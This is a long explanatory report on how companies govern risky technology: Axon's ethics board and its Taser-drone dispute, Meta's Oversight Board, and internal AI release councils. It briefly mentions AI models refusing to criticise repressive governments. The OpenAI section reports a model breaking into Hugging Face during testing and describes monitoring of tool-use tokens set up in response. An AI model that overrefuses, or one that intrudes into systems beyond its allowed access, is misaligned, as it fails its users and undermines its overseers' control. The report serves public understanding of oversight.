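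### Face recognition and the social media tool

In its first report, the board advised Axon to keep face recognition off body cameras. Members had discussed three fairly mild uses: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. Even these worried them, because face recognition made many mistakes on body-camera footage and worked less well on women, young people and people of colour. A false match with the "most wanted" list could make an officer expect trouble from an innocent person.

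Axon followed this advice the same year, but gave up less than it might seem. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were building a product to match faces, and a camera's battery couldn't have lasted through a shift of continuous scanning. The advice was also conditional. Members wrote that the technology was not "currently" reliable enough and that they would reconsider if it improved.

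The social media tool was much closer to being a product. It let members of the public capture a post or web page and send it to the police through Axon Citizen, a service for collecting evidence. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos and over-policing. Axon disconnected the tool from Axon Citizen, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. The members who resigned later described Axon as "withdrawing" the tool, which suggests Axon went slightly further than disconnecting it.

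Axon also adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations on a licence plate reader for patrol cars. It rejected other advice, which Friedman accepted as part of the arrangement. He told the Associated Press that what mattered was that Axon decided after a thoughtful discussion (*Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, carried by Fronteras Desk).

### A year of study and an 8–4 vote

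Axon had been exploring a Taser drone since at least 2016. In his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, Smith imagined one stopping a shooting at a daycare centre. In 2021 the company told the board about ION, a planned Taser that could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), written by the members who resigned, gives the most detailed account of what followed.

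Several members thought that some uses, such as controlling crowds or patrolling the border, were unacceptable. The board decided to consider only situations in which police face an armed person they can't safely approach. The Taser of the time had a maximum range of 25 feet, so officers in this position might use their guns. A drone could get close enough to stun the person instead.

The members then designed the safest pilot programme they could think of, so they would have something specific to vote on. The drone's Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it was within the rules. Officers would operate the drone from the scene, local lawmakers would have to approve its use, and the public could see video of each incident. Axon could disable the drones of a police force that misused them.

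Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers make police less violent. Only three of the studies it found could say much about cause and effect:

- In Chicago, officers used force 10% more often after they got Tasers and didn't use their guns any less. Use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials.
- In Britain, officers used force 23% more often on shifts when some of them carried Tasers. But the study didn't assign the Tasers at random, so more aggressive officers may have been the first to sign up for them.
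- In Las Vegas, officers chose Tasers in place of more serious force, but this was in a training exercise where they were in no danger.

In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. The four supporters thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities, given that American police were shooting and killing more than 1,000 people a year. The other eight agreed that the drone might save lives, but they didn't trust all the police forces that might eventually buy it. Some forces don't enforce the rules they already have on Tasers. Vetting the forces would be of limited help, because officers change jobs. In a typical year, Florida police agencies employ nearly 1,100 officers who were previously fired from a police job.

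These arguments are stronger against selling the drone widely than against a pilot in a few well-run cities. But a successful pilot would have made wider sales hard to resist, and members also feared that rivals would copy the drone without the safeguards.

### From Uvalde to the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Police waited more than an hour before confronting him. A week later an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company was going to announce Taser drones for schools, and Friedman called an emergency video meeting that night. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). The board had discussed school shootings only briefly and had never evaluated drones for them, and members begged Axon to wait.

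Smith announced the plan on Thursday 2 June. According to Barrett's *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (2022), the drones would sit in school ceilings in cases that looked like smoke detectors. When a teacher pressed a panic button, a trained pilot would fly one to the gunman by remote control, with help from cameras in the school. Axon's share price rose nearly 6%.

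The press release mentioned the board's earlier opposition about 1,200 words in. After widespread criticism, Axon posted a new, unanimous statement from the board that called the decision "deeply regrettable". Even the members who had wanted a police pilot objected. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and a drone can't open a classroom door. Smith suggested that the drones could use special vents.

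On Sunday 5 June, Wael Abd-Almageed, a computer engineer on the board, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Later that day, Smith announced that Axon was pausing the project. The nine published their resignation statement on Monday.

The board most likely had 12 members at the time. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), a press release issued that Monday, gave the number as 13. But Abd-Almageed and his colleagues later wrote that there were 12, Dastin and Dave also reported 12, and the votes add up to 12. The figure of 13 may have come from an old list. Nine members signed the resignation statement and four people who had been on the board in early 2021 did not, which makes 13, but one of those four had probably left by June 2022.

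### Whether Axon broke its promise

In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine wrote that Axon had "bypassed" its commitment to consult them, though they had always known they were only advisers. They had also warned the company for years against constant real-time surveillance, which the school plan relied on. Many of them thought Axon was exploiting the shootings in Uvalde and in Buffalo, New York, where a gunman had attacked a supermarket earlier that May.

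Smith denied this, saying that a school drone was only an idea, years from any launch, and that he had announced it to start a public debate. He told the Associated Press that if he had waited six months, people would have forgotten the pain and focused on what could go wrong. He also regretted that the nine had left before Axon could answer their technical questions. But according to Gizmodo, he conceded in a blog post that his passion had led the company to move too quickly.

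Axon had not launched a product, but its promise also covered technology that it was still considering, and Smith had tweeted that Axon was "officially beginning development". Two days' notice of the announcement gave the board little chance to discuss the pros and cons.

Smith made a better argument for keeping the board advisory on Reddit, where he wrote that if it could overrule the company, Axon would have to add more members who favoured the police, which would defeat the purpose of inviting critics. Other companies may face the same trade-off, since executives are more willing to listen to hostile advisers who can't overrule them. But the nine had asked only for the discussion that Axon had promised, not for a veto.

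Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser who had voted for the police trial of armed drones, resigned alongside opponents of the technology. She told The Record that the school plan felt "fanciful".

Less is known about why the others stayed. Smith said the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone proposal, so some of those who remained may have objected to it less. One member who stayed told The New York Times that he hoped to mitigate any harms, according to ADN America's *Arizona taser company Axon scraps plan to put one on a drone* (2022). He had little time to do so because the board disbanded soon afterwards.

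### The successor council and the drone maker

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, and the next month it added a British branch. Like the old board, the council can only advise. It reviews "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*.

Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led it (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*). The Markup could find no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles. Axon declined to make members available for interviews and appeared to have removed the old board's reports from its website. The company has since published a report on the council's 2023 work.

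By January 2023, Smith was promoting drones again, at an Axon conference in Las Vegas. That year the Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, submitted a shareholder proposal to end Axon's work on Taser drones. The foundation complained that Smith would not commit to following the new council's advice. Axon answered that a drone could probably have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but it didn't share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

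In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and small ground vehicles. Some can make a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle to distract people. In September an Axon spokesperson told The Markup that the company had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring the idea. He said interest was highest in "areas of public safety", which suggests that Axon had become less interested in using the drones in schools. It is unclear how far the work has gone since.

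### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Up to 50 officers would take part, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The software checks faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). The watch list is similar to the "most wanted" list that the ethics board discussed in 2019.

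The trial addresses some of the board's earlier concerns. Officers receive no alerts while wearing the cameras, so a false match can't make them suspect someone in front of them. Police and Axon say they delete images that don't match the list, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). But the board had also wanted an open, democratic decision before any police force adopted the technology. Edmonton's police hadn't obtained approval from Alberta's privacy commissioner, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", while Friedman objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting, the Daily Herald reported.

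### What resigning achieved and what it cost

Smith was still defending the school drones on Friday 3 June 2022, but he paused the project two days later as most of his advisers were leaving. The resignations were probably decisive, but he was under other pressure too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had urged people to challenge Smith during his question-and-answer session on Reddit, and later thanked them for doing so (EFF 2022). Axon also lost no sales by pausing, since it had no drone to sell.

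The nine also published the arguments on both sides of the drone vote. They could do this without breaking their confidentiality agreements because Axon had announced the drones itself. But Axon had agreed to a public report before the dispute, so they might have been able to publish much of this without resigning.

In return, they gave up the chance to see products before Axon announced them. In 2019 the board had stressed that advice works best before a company starts designing a product, when changes are easier to make. Axon later replaced the board with a council led by one of its executives. Other companies may have learned to choose advisers who are less likely to resign.

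Resigning was probably still the right choice. The members' advice was much less useful if Axon could skip the discussion whenever Smith was in a hurry, and staying would have made them appear to endorse a plan they thought dangerous. They also had to protect their reputations among campaigners who had criticised them for working with Axon at all. Some of these critics later wrote to Friedman that he had been right both to do the work and to stop.

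But resignation is a form of pressure that members can use only once. When Axon returned to face recognition in 2025, Friedman could criticise the trial in the press, but Axon no longer had to consult him before starting it.

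## Meta's Oversight Board since 2018 as a model for AI companies

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has promised to obey its Oversight Board, but only on whether a particular post stays up. Axon's advisers could only complain or resign when the company stopped listening to them. The board took its first cases in 2020, and Meta says it has followed every one of these rulings. Several board members now want AI companies to set up something similar.

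### From a pitch to a charter

In January 2018 Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, pitched Facebook (now Meta) an independent committee to review its content decisions, according to Harvard Law School's *Harvard Law professor plays instrumental role*. Critics blamed the company for spreading hatred during the mass killing of Rohingya people in Myanmar, and in March the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of users. In April Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, raised the idea of a body "almost like a Supreme Court", according to Lawfare's *Facebook’s New ‘Supreme Court’ Could Revolutionize Online Speech*, and in November he announced that he would build one.

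Facebook published the board's charter in September 2019. It allowed for up to 40 part-time members, according to Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019), though in 2026 there are only about 20. Facebook chose the first co-chairs, then selected the other initial members jointly with them (Facebook, 2019). Since then, a committee of the board has chosen new members, and trustees formally appoint them. Members serve fixed terms, and the trustees can't remove them for their rulings.

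Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already put in. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Stephen Neal, the lawyer who chairs the six trustees, is also a director of Nvidia, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. Nvidia sells AI chips to Meta, so this tie would matter more if the board started judging AI models.

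### What binds Meta and what doesn't

Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but can refuse.

In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. In *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a board member and law professor, recalled that the members waited anxiously because Hun Sen might have thrown Facebook out of the country. Meta removed the video but refused the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months.

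### The Trump case from start to finish

A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can apply to the board. A committee of board members picks a few cases, the public gets two weeks to comment, and a five-member panel makes a decision for the full board to ratify. An early Oversight Board timetable allowed up to 90 days for this, counted from Facebook's final decision. Facebook can also refer cases itself, as it did with the board's most famous case.

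On 6 January 2021, while his supporters were attacking the US Capitol, Donald Trump posted a video in which he told them to go home but also said that he loved them and that the election had been stolen. Facebook removed the video and a later post, and the next day it suspended him indefinitely. Two weeks later it asked the board whether the suspension was right.

More than 9,000 people and organisations sent comments, and the board accepted a statement on Trump's behalf. It also sent Facebook 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven of them, including questions about whether its ranking had made Trump's posts more visible.

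On 5 May the board upheld the suspension but objected to its indefinite length, because no Facebook rule provided for such a penalty. It gave the company six months to choose a proportionate one. In June Facebook set the suspension at two years, counted from its original start, and published a scale of penalties for public figures who stir up unrest. It restored Trump's accounts in early 2023. In January 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension.

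Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, a review from December 2025, complains that the board "punted" the decision back to Meta. This is a little unfair, since a company that invents a penalty shouldn't expect outsiders to write the rule for it afterwards, but the ruling did leave the main question to Facebook.

The recommendations had mixed results too. In August 2022, Meta created a protocol for handling crises because the board had asked for one. The board also asked Facebook to examine how its design choices might have contributed to the tensions behind the riot. Facebook agreed only in part, pointing to research it was already doing with academics.

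### Two hundred rulings and three hundred recommendations

By December 2025 the board had published more than 200 decisions. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of that month (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). The board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, states that Meta has implemented 75% of the board's recommendations. Two board members more carefully describe these recommendations as adopted "either whole or in part" (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*). The board's home page gives a lower figure, 60% implemented or in progress, alongside what looks like an older count of recommendations.

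The five-year report doesn't give a total for overturned decisions, but a high share of reversals wouldn't prove much. The board chooses its own cases, and Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the board's creation from inside Facebook, points out that many of them are plain mistakes that the company is happy to correct.

The board's rulings directly affect very few people. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from users whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. The board's recommendations can affect many more posts. The Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", once led to more removals than any other word on Meta's platforms, because Meta treated it as praise whenever it appeared near the name of someone on its list of dangerous people. After Meta relaxed the rule on the board's advice, the board's data team found that the daily number of widely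 viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. The board also pressed Meta to label AI-generated content, and over 29 days in October 2024 Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items.

Before joining, Yoshino kept asking whether the board's decisions would be binding, because he didn't want to be an ornament or a "heat shield" for Meta. He now thinks its non-binding recommendations have done more good than its binding decisions. The board's co-chair Paolo Carozza told Platformer much the same, calling it "a little bit of a fiction" that single rulings mean much by themselves.

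### What Meta didn't tell the board

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal revealed how Facebook's cross-check programme worked, using documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Cross-check gave millions of prominent users extra reviews before Facebook removed their posts. Facebook hadn't mentioned the programme when referring the Trump case, and later told the board it affected only a small number of decisions. That October the board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming. Facebook admitted its wording could mislead people.

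Facebook then asked the board for advice on cross-check. The board found that harmful posts by favoured users could stay up for days, and sometimes months, including the time when most people see them. It made 32 recommendations in December 2022, and Meta accepted 26 at least in part. Meta later reported that it was clearing most of the review queue 96% faster. It refused to publicly label the accounts that got special treatment.

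The board did well here once it knew what to ask, but it might never have asked without a whistleblower.

Meta has also withdrawn a question from the board. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the company asked for guidance on posts about the war, then retracted the request, citing safety concerns. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* pointed out that Russia had been threatening technology companies' staff since at least September 2021, so the danger was not new. Protecting employees is a good reason to withdraw a question, but the board was left with no say on one of the hardest problems Meta faced that year.

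### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and would allow some posts that its hate speech rules had previously banned. Platformer reports that the announcement blindsided the board, so Meta apparently did not consult it. The board welcomed the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking.

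The board was blunter in April, when it said that Meta had made the change "hastily" and recommended studying how well the replacement, Community Notes, worked (Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025)). Community Notes lets users write and rate corrections. In two closely watched cases about anti-transgender posts, a divided board upheld Meta's decisions to leave them up.

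Meta asked the board's advice before extending Community Notes to other countries. In September 2026 Meta was planning to test the system in 16 Latin American countries, and the board warned of risks but also noted benefits for free speech. This consultation was an improvement, although it began only after Meta had made the most controversial change in the United States.

The board is still active in late 2026. It has begun reviewing decisions to disable whole accounts, and in October its co-chairs criticised how Meta had handled content about Brazil's election and an Instagram account belonging to "No Kings", an American protest movement. Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). The board's trust has enough money to last until 2027, and Meta remains its only funder, so the board will soon need another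 funding commitment from the company it criticises.

### Strong powers over a small subject

No other company-created body covered so far has had this combination of powers and protections. Meta can't take back the Oversight Board's money or remove a member over a ruling, and it has to respond to the board publicly. The board has also outlasted the political mood in which it was created. Klonick reports that senior people at Meta who once tried to kill the project have come to like it, partly because the members do difficult thinking for them.

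Critics answer that the board has authority over the things that matter least to Meta. Its binding power does not cover advertising, which is how Meta makes its money, or the selection of posts people see, which is how Meta keeps their attention. Platformer cites internal projections, which Meta disputes, that the company would earn $16 billion in 2024 from scams and adverts for banned goods, and complains that the board did not respond. It also suggests that the board does the most good in countries that Meta's leaders care least about.

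The board members' pay may also make them timid. Klonick told Platformer that some members would rather not give up "a very nice paycheck", though she still thought the project was worth doing and reluctantly gave it a C. A spokesman for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a campaign group, called on all the members to resign (Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025)).

Both sides are largely right. The board is unusually strong within its remit, but Meta wrote that remit and kept decisions that could cost it a lot of money outside it. The Hun Sen ruling is a partial exception, since complying with it could have shut Meta out of Cambodia. The legal scholar Douek writes in *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term* that the board has power over Meta only for as long as Meta permits it.

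Yoshino rejects the suspicion that the board helps Meta avoid regulation, pointing out that it didn't stop the European Union from regulating social media. But the board could still have had a smaller effect, such as making the law milder or delaying it.

### Proposals for AI developers

In July 2026 Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, another board member, proposed that leading AI companies create independent bodies to make specific decisions and publish their reasons. They want irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, members from around the world, and a clear line between binding decisions and advice. They also want the bodies to apply standards that the company can't rewrite, such as international human rights law.

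*AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, written for Just Security by a founding member of the Oversight Board, proposes a body that would include engineers and behavioural scientists as well as lawyers. An industry-wide fund would pay for it, so that no single company does. The body would also have a mandate to issue guidance before harm occurs, because the author thinks that reviewing cases one at a time afterwards is too slow for AI.

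Suzanne Nossel, also a board member, has called for a bill of rights for users of Anthropic's Claude and a way to enforce the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for the model. The board pays, or has paid, everyone who made these proposals, which gives them a reason to think well of its design but doesn't make the proposals wrong.

The board has also done some work on AI. In 2026 it ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a British local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. In July it published a study finding that leading AI models were twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments (Constantin, 2026, *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*). Other companies can ignore such a study. According to Platformer, the board has said much less about Meta's own chatbots, even after it emerged that company policy had let them engage in "sensual"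 roleplay with children.

### Where a model differs from a post

Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post in minutes, and an AI company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers. But once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model, whatever a board later decides. A ruling three months after such a release could at best influence the company's next release.

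A single ruling also has less effect on an AI model than on a social network. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a satirical poem about a king, and a board decides on appeal that it should have complied. The company can send that user a poem, but the next person will ask for something slightly different and probably get another refusal. To fix the general problem, the company would have to retrain the model or change its instructions, which might make it too willing to comply with other requests. Meta's software can apply a ruling to other copies of a disputed picture, but chatbot conversations are rarely identical.

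An AI board that copied Meta's division of powers would have binding authority over individual outputs, such as a poem, but could only make recommendations about training. To have much influence, it would need binding power over something larger, such as the written rules for how a model should behave or the decision to release it. Companies will be much more reluctant to give up that power.

Release decisions also raise problems of secrecy and speed. The Oversight Board publishes a description of each case and invites comments. An AI company that did this before a launch would reveal its plans to rivals, and might alert criminals to a weakness that its engineers hadn't fixed. The board's expedited cases can take 30 days and some ordinary ones take most of a year, while a company with a launch date may want an answer within a week. A body that decided on releases would need members with continuous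 access to confidential tests and would have to publish its reasons afterwards, which would make it more like a committee of directors than a court. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of directors, and press reports in 2024 compared it with Meta's board, but the committee's decisions are not public.

The design fits users' complaints better. A board could decide whether an AI company was right to ban someone's account, and use a pattern of bad refusals to argue for changing the rules. It could also investigate a whole system, as the Oversight Board did with cross-check, if the company had to hand over the documents.

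### Why other companies stayed away

Facebook hoped that other platforms would adopt its model, but none has. Yoshino approached people he knew at several technology companies and had "one door slammed in our face after another". The companies had little reason to trust their secrets to a body that seemed to be controlled by Meta, or to let Meta take the credit. They could also learn from the board's published opinions without paying for its work, and some told Yoshino that they did.

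Yoshino concludes that if one AI company sets up a board, its rivals probably won't join later. He would prefer several companies to fund several shared bodies from the start, so that no single body has too much power. Companies that had considered creating their own boards told Klonick they didn't have to because their reputations weren't as bad as Meta's. Yoshino expects AI companies won't act until they have a crisis comparable to Meta's.

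## Review councils inside AI companies, 2016–2026

AI companies that don't want an outside board still have to decide which customers to refuse and which models to release. Most of the large ones use internal review councils, and the council members work for the people whose plans they review.

| Council | Members | Who has the last word | Can the chief executive overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Aether committee and sensitive-use panel | Researchers, engineers and lawyers | Senior executives | Yes |
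| IBM's AI Ethics Board | Staff from across the company | The board, with senior executives above it | No known rule prevents it |
| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council | More than a dozen top executives and engineers | The council | No known rule prevents it |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Executives and senior researchers | These councils or a Google-wide one | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | One executive | The officer and the chief executive together | Not alone, under the 2024 policy |
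| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Staff chosen by the company's leaders | The chief executive or a delegate | Yes |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board | People from both companies | Supposedly the joint board | Unclear, but Microsoft once went ahead without it |

### Microsoft turns down a police force

By 2017 Microsoft had set up Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), a committee that advises its senior leaders on AI. One of its working groups dealt with "sensitive uses", which Microsoft defines as uses that could affect somebody's legal position or chances in life, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten their human rights.

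Employees have to report such projects. Since 2019 an Office of Responsible AI has sorted the reports and given most teams written guidance. It refers new or difficult questions to a panel of specialists from across the company, and the hardest ones go to senior executives. A sales team that disagrees with the decision can try to persuade those executives or come back with a safer proposal.

One early request came from a California police force that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to scan the face of anyone they stopped. Microsoft refused the sale because it concluded that the software, trained mostly on pictures of white men, would lead police to hold innocent women and members of minorities too often, its president, Brad Smith, said at Stanford in April 2019. Microsoft had also refused to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that wasn't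 free, but it had agreed to supply a prison, where it thought the use would be limited and would make people safer.

The Office of Responsible AI had received more than 900 cases by the end of 2023, about 300 of them that year. Microsoft hasn't said how many it turned down, so it's hard to know whether the police case was typical.

### Fever cameras, loans and facial expressions

IBM's AI Ethics Board, which dates from about 2018, takes cases from "focal points", employees in each business unit who look out for ethical problems. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic a client asked IBM to adapt face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. Christina Montgomery, who co-chaired the board, told Reuters in 2021 that it had declined because people could do the checks by hand, without storing anyone's photograph. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Three years later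 it won a British government contract for a biometric system that included face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system wasn't for mass surveillance.

At Google, two committees nicknamed Lemonaid and Iced Tea reviewed the cloud business, and the Advanced Technology Review Council handled questions that affected the whole company. In 2020 a financial firm wanted Google's help deciding whom to lend money to. The roughly 20 managers, social scientists and engineers on Lemonaid discussed the idea for weeks and voted unanimously against it, because they worried that software trained on past loans would repeat past discrimination. Lemonaid had already rejected three similar proposals, and it now told the sales staff to skip all deals about creditworthiness until someone solved the problem.

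The Advanced Technology Review Council also held back new services for reading people's emotions that year, partly on the grounds that the same expression can mean different things in different cultures. Iced Tea then blocked 13 emotions that Google had planned to add to an image-analysis tool, including embarrassment and contentment. Google's own managers gave these details to Reuters for the same 2021 article, and companies are more likely to volunteer stories in which they behaved well.

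### The chatbot that reviewers wanted to hold back

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within two weeks, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council met to discuss the company's AI plans, The New York Times reported in January 2023. Google also planned a "green lane" to get products through its ethics reviews faster.

In early 2023 Google's responsible innovation team assessed Bard, the company's competitor to ChatGPT. Two reviewers recommended against releasing it, according to The New York Times. Their director, Jen Gennai, changed their document before passing it on. She told reporters that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added to the list of risks, and that senior leaders from product, research and business then chose to proceed with a limited, experimental launch. Google released Bard on 21 March.

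If a manager can rewrite the reviewers' report, the council may never get to weigh their recommendation, and the executives above may believe that nobody objected. That risk remains even if Gennai was right about the assumptions, and even though Bard's early mistakes were mostly embarrassing rather than catastrophic.

### Who approves a model at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products against the company's principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, concentrates on extreme risks from very powerful systems. Under the company's 2025 safety framework, testers look for early signs that a model is close to a dangerous ability. If they find any, staff write a response plan, which one or both of these councils, or a Google-wide compliance council, must approve.

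In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered Google's early warning for cyberattack capabilities. Google responded by testing more often, and concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level. The company had released an experimental version on 25 March, about three weeks before it published its first safety document for the model, which was rather thin. Outsiders therefore couldn't check Google's reasoning when the model was released, and they still don't know which council approved what.

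At Anthropic, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes sure the company follows its safety framework. Co-founder Jared Kaplan has held the post since October 2024. Under the version of the framework published that month, staff wrote a report on what a new model could do, and an internal team looked for flaws in the report. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had to decide together whether the evidence was good enough and tell the board of directors their decision. Employees could report a suspected breach to the officer, or to the directors if the complaint was about the officer.

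In May 2025 Anthropic's testers could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, though they had not shown that it would. As a precaution, the company released the model with its stricter set of protections. This was a sensible decision, but it did not require the company to give up the launch.

Kaplan had the formal power to refuse to sign, which most of the other reviewers lacked. But he is also Anthropic's chief science officer and owns part of the company, and Anthropic can change the rules he enforces. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Kaplan defended the change in *Time*, arguing that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone.

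### OpenAI's advisers and the Astra model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* created the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023 to bring together expertise from across the company. The April 2025 version of the framework describes the group's role in unusual detail. The company's leaders appoint members for one year at a time and choose the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

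For a model with a dangerous ability, the group receives one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. It is supposed to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a delegate then decides. Leaders can also decide without the group, since under the framework it has no power to "filibuster". Appeals above the chief executive can go only to the directors, whose safety committee can ask for information and review decisions.

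The group may also have to judge a decision to weaken the safeguards. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, OpenAI can relax its own requirements. Before doing so, it must announce the change and confirm that it wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

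Reviewers can lack time as well as authority. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into about a week, and that the company invited employees to the launch party before the results were in. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

OpenAI moved more slowly with Astra in the summer of 2026. On 6 August, after several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The framework requires safeguards for such a model while it is still in development.

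OpenAI paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It also started checking every token (a word or part of a word) that Astra processed when using tools, so that staff would learn of worrying activity within 30 minutes. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI hadn't been running it on the model that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test that July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what that model could do.

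On 1 September OpenAI put Astra in the Critical category, making it the first model in that category (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). It released the model two days later, after isolating its development systems more strictly and encrypting saved copies (OpenAI's *Safety overview*). A limited set of organisations got access first, and only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

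So a test result delayed an important product and made it safer, even though Sam Altman or someone he had chosen had the final say. OpenAI's staff were better prepared than its framework, which the company had expected in 2025 to update before any model became Critical. It announced a rewrite only on 18 August, eleven days after warning that Astra might already have reached that level.

### The test in India

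Microsoft and OpenAI also have a joint council, the Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. The companies agreed on levels of ability that trigger a review before a model's first release, and used the process for GPT-4. In principle, the board should be harder to ignore than a committee inside one company, because neither chief executive employs all its members.

But in late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint board's approval. The users didn't know what they were trying. When The New York Times reported the unapproved test in June 2024, Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed that it had run small tests and said the board had approved them afterwards. In April 2026 The New Yorker added that OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing,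 report claims*.

Microsoft released the model first and got approval later, almost the reverse of the intended process. The test may have done no harm, and a small trial is one way to find out how a model behaves. But Microsoft already had the model and could put it into Bing by itself. If the release had needed a technical key that only the joint board could supply, the engineers would have had to ask the board before the test.

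Altman reportedly didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* mentions a meeting he attended without telling them about the test, but also notes that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the account's allegations.

### Moving the people who do the tests

A council depends on the staff who test models and write its reports, and executives can reorganise those staff without changing the council. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in October 2022 and closed it the following March, Platformer reported. An executive had told the team that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept Aether and the Office of Responsible AI. In 2024 Google split up the responsible innovation team that had reviewed Bard.

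In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* that the company described the change as "streamlining". OpenAI then denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

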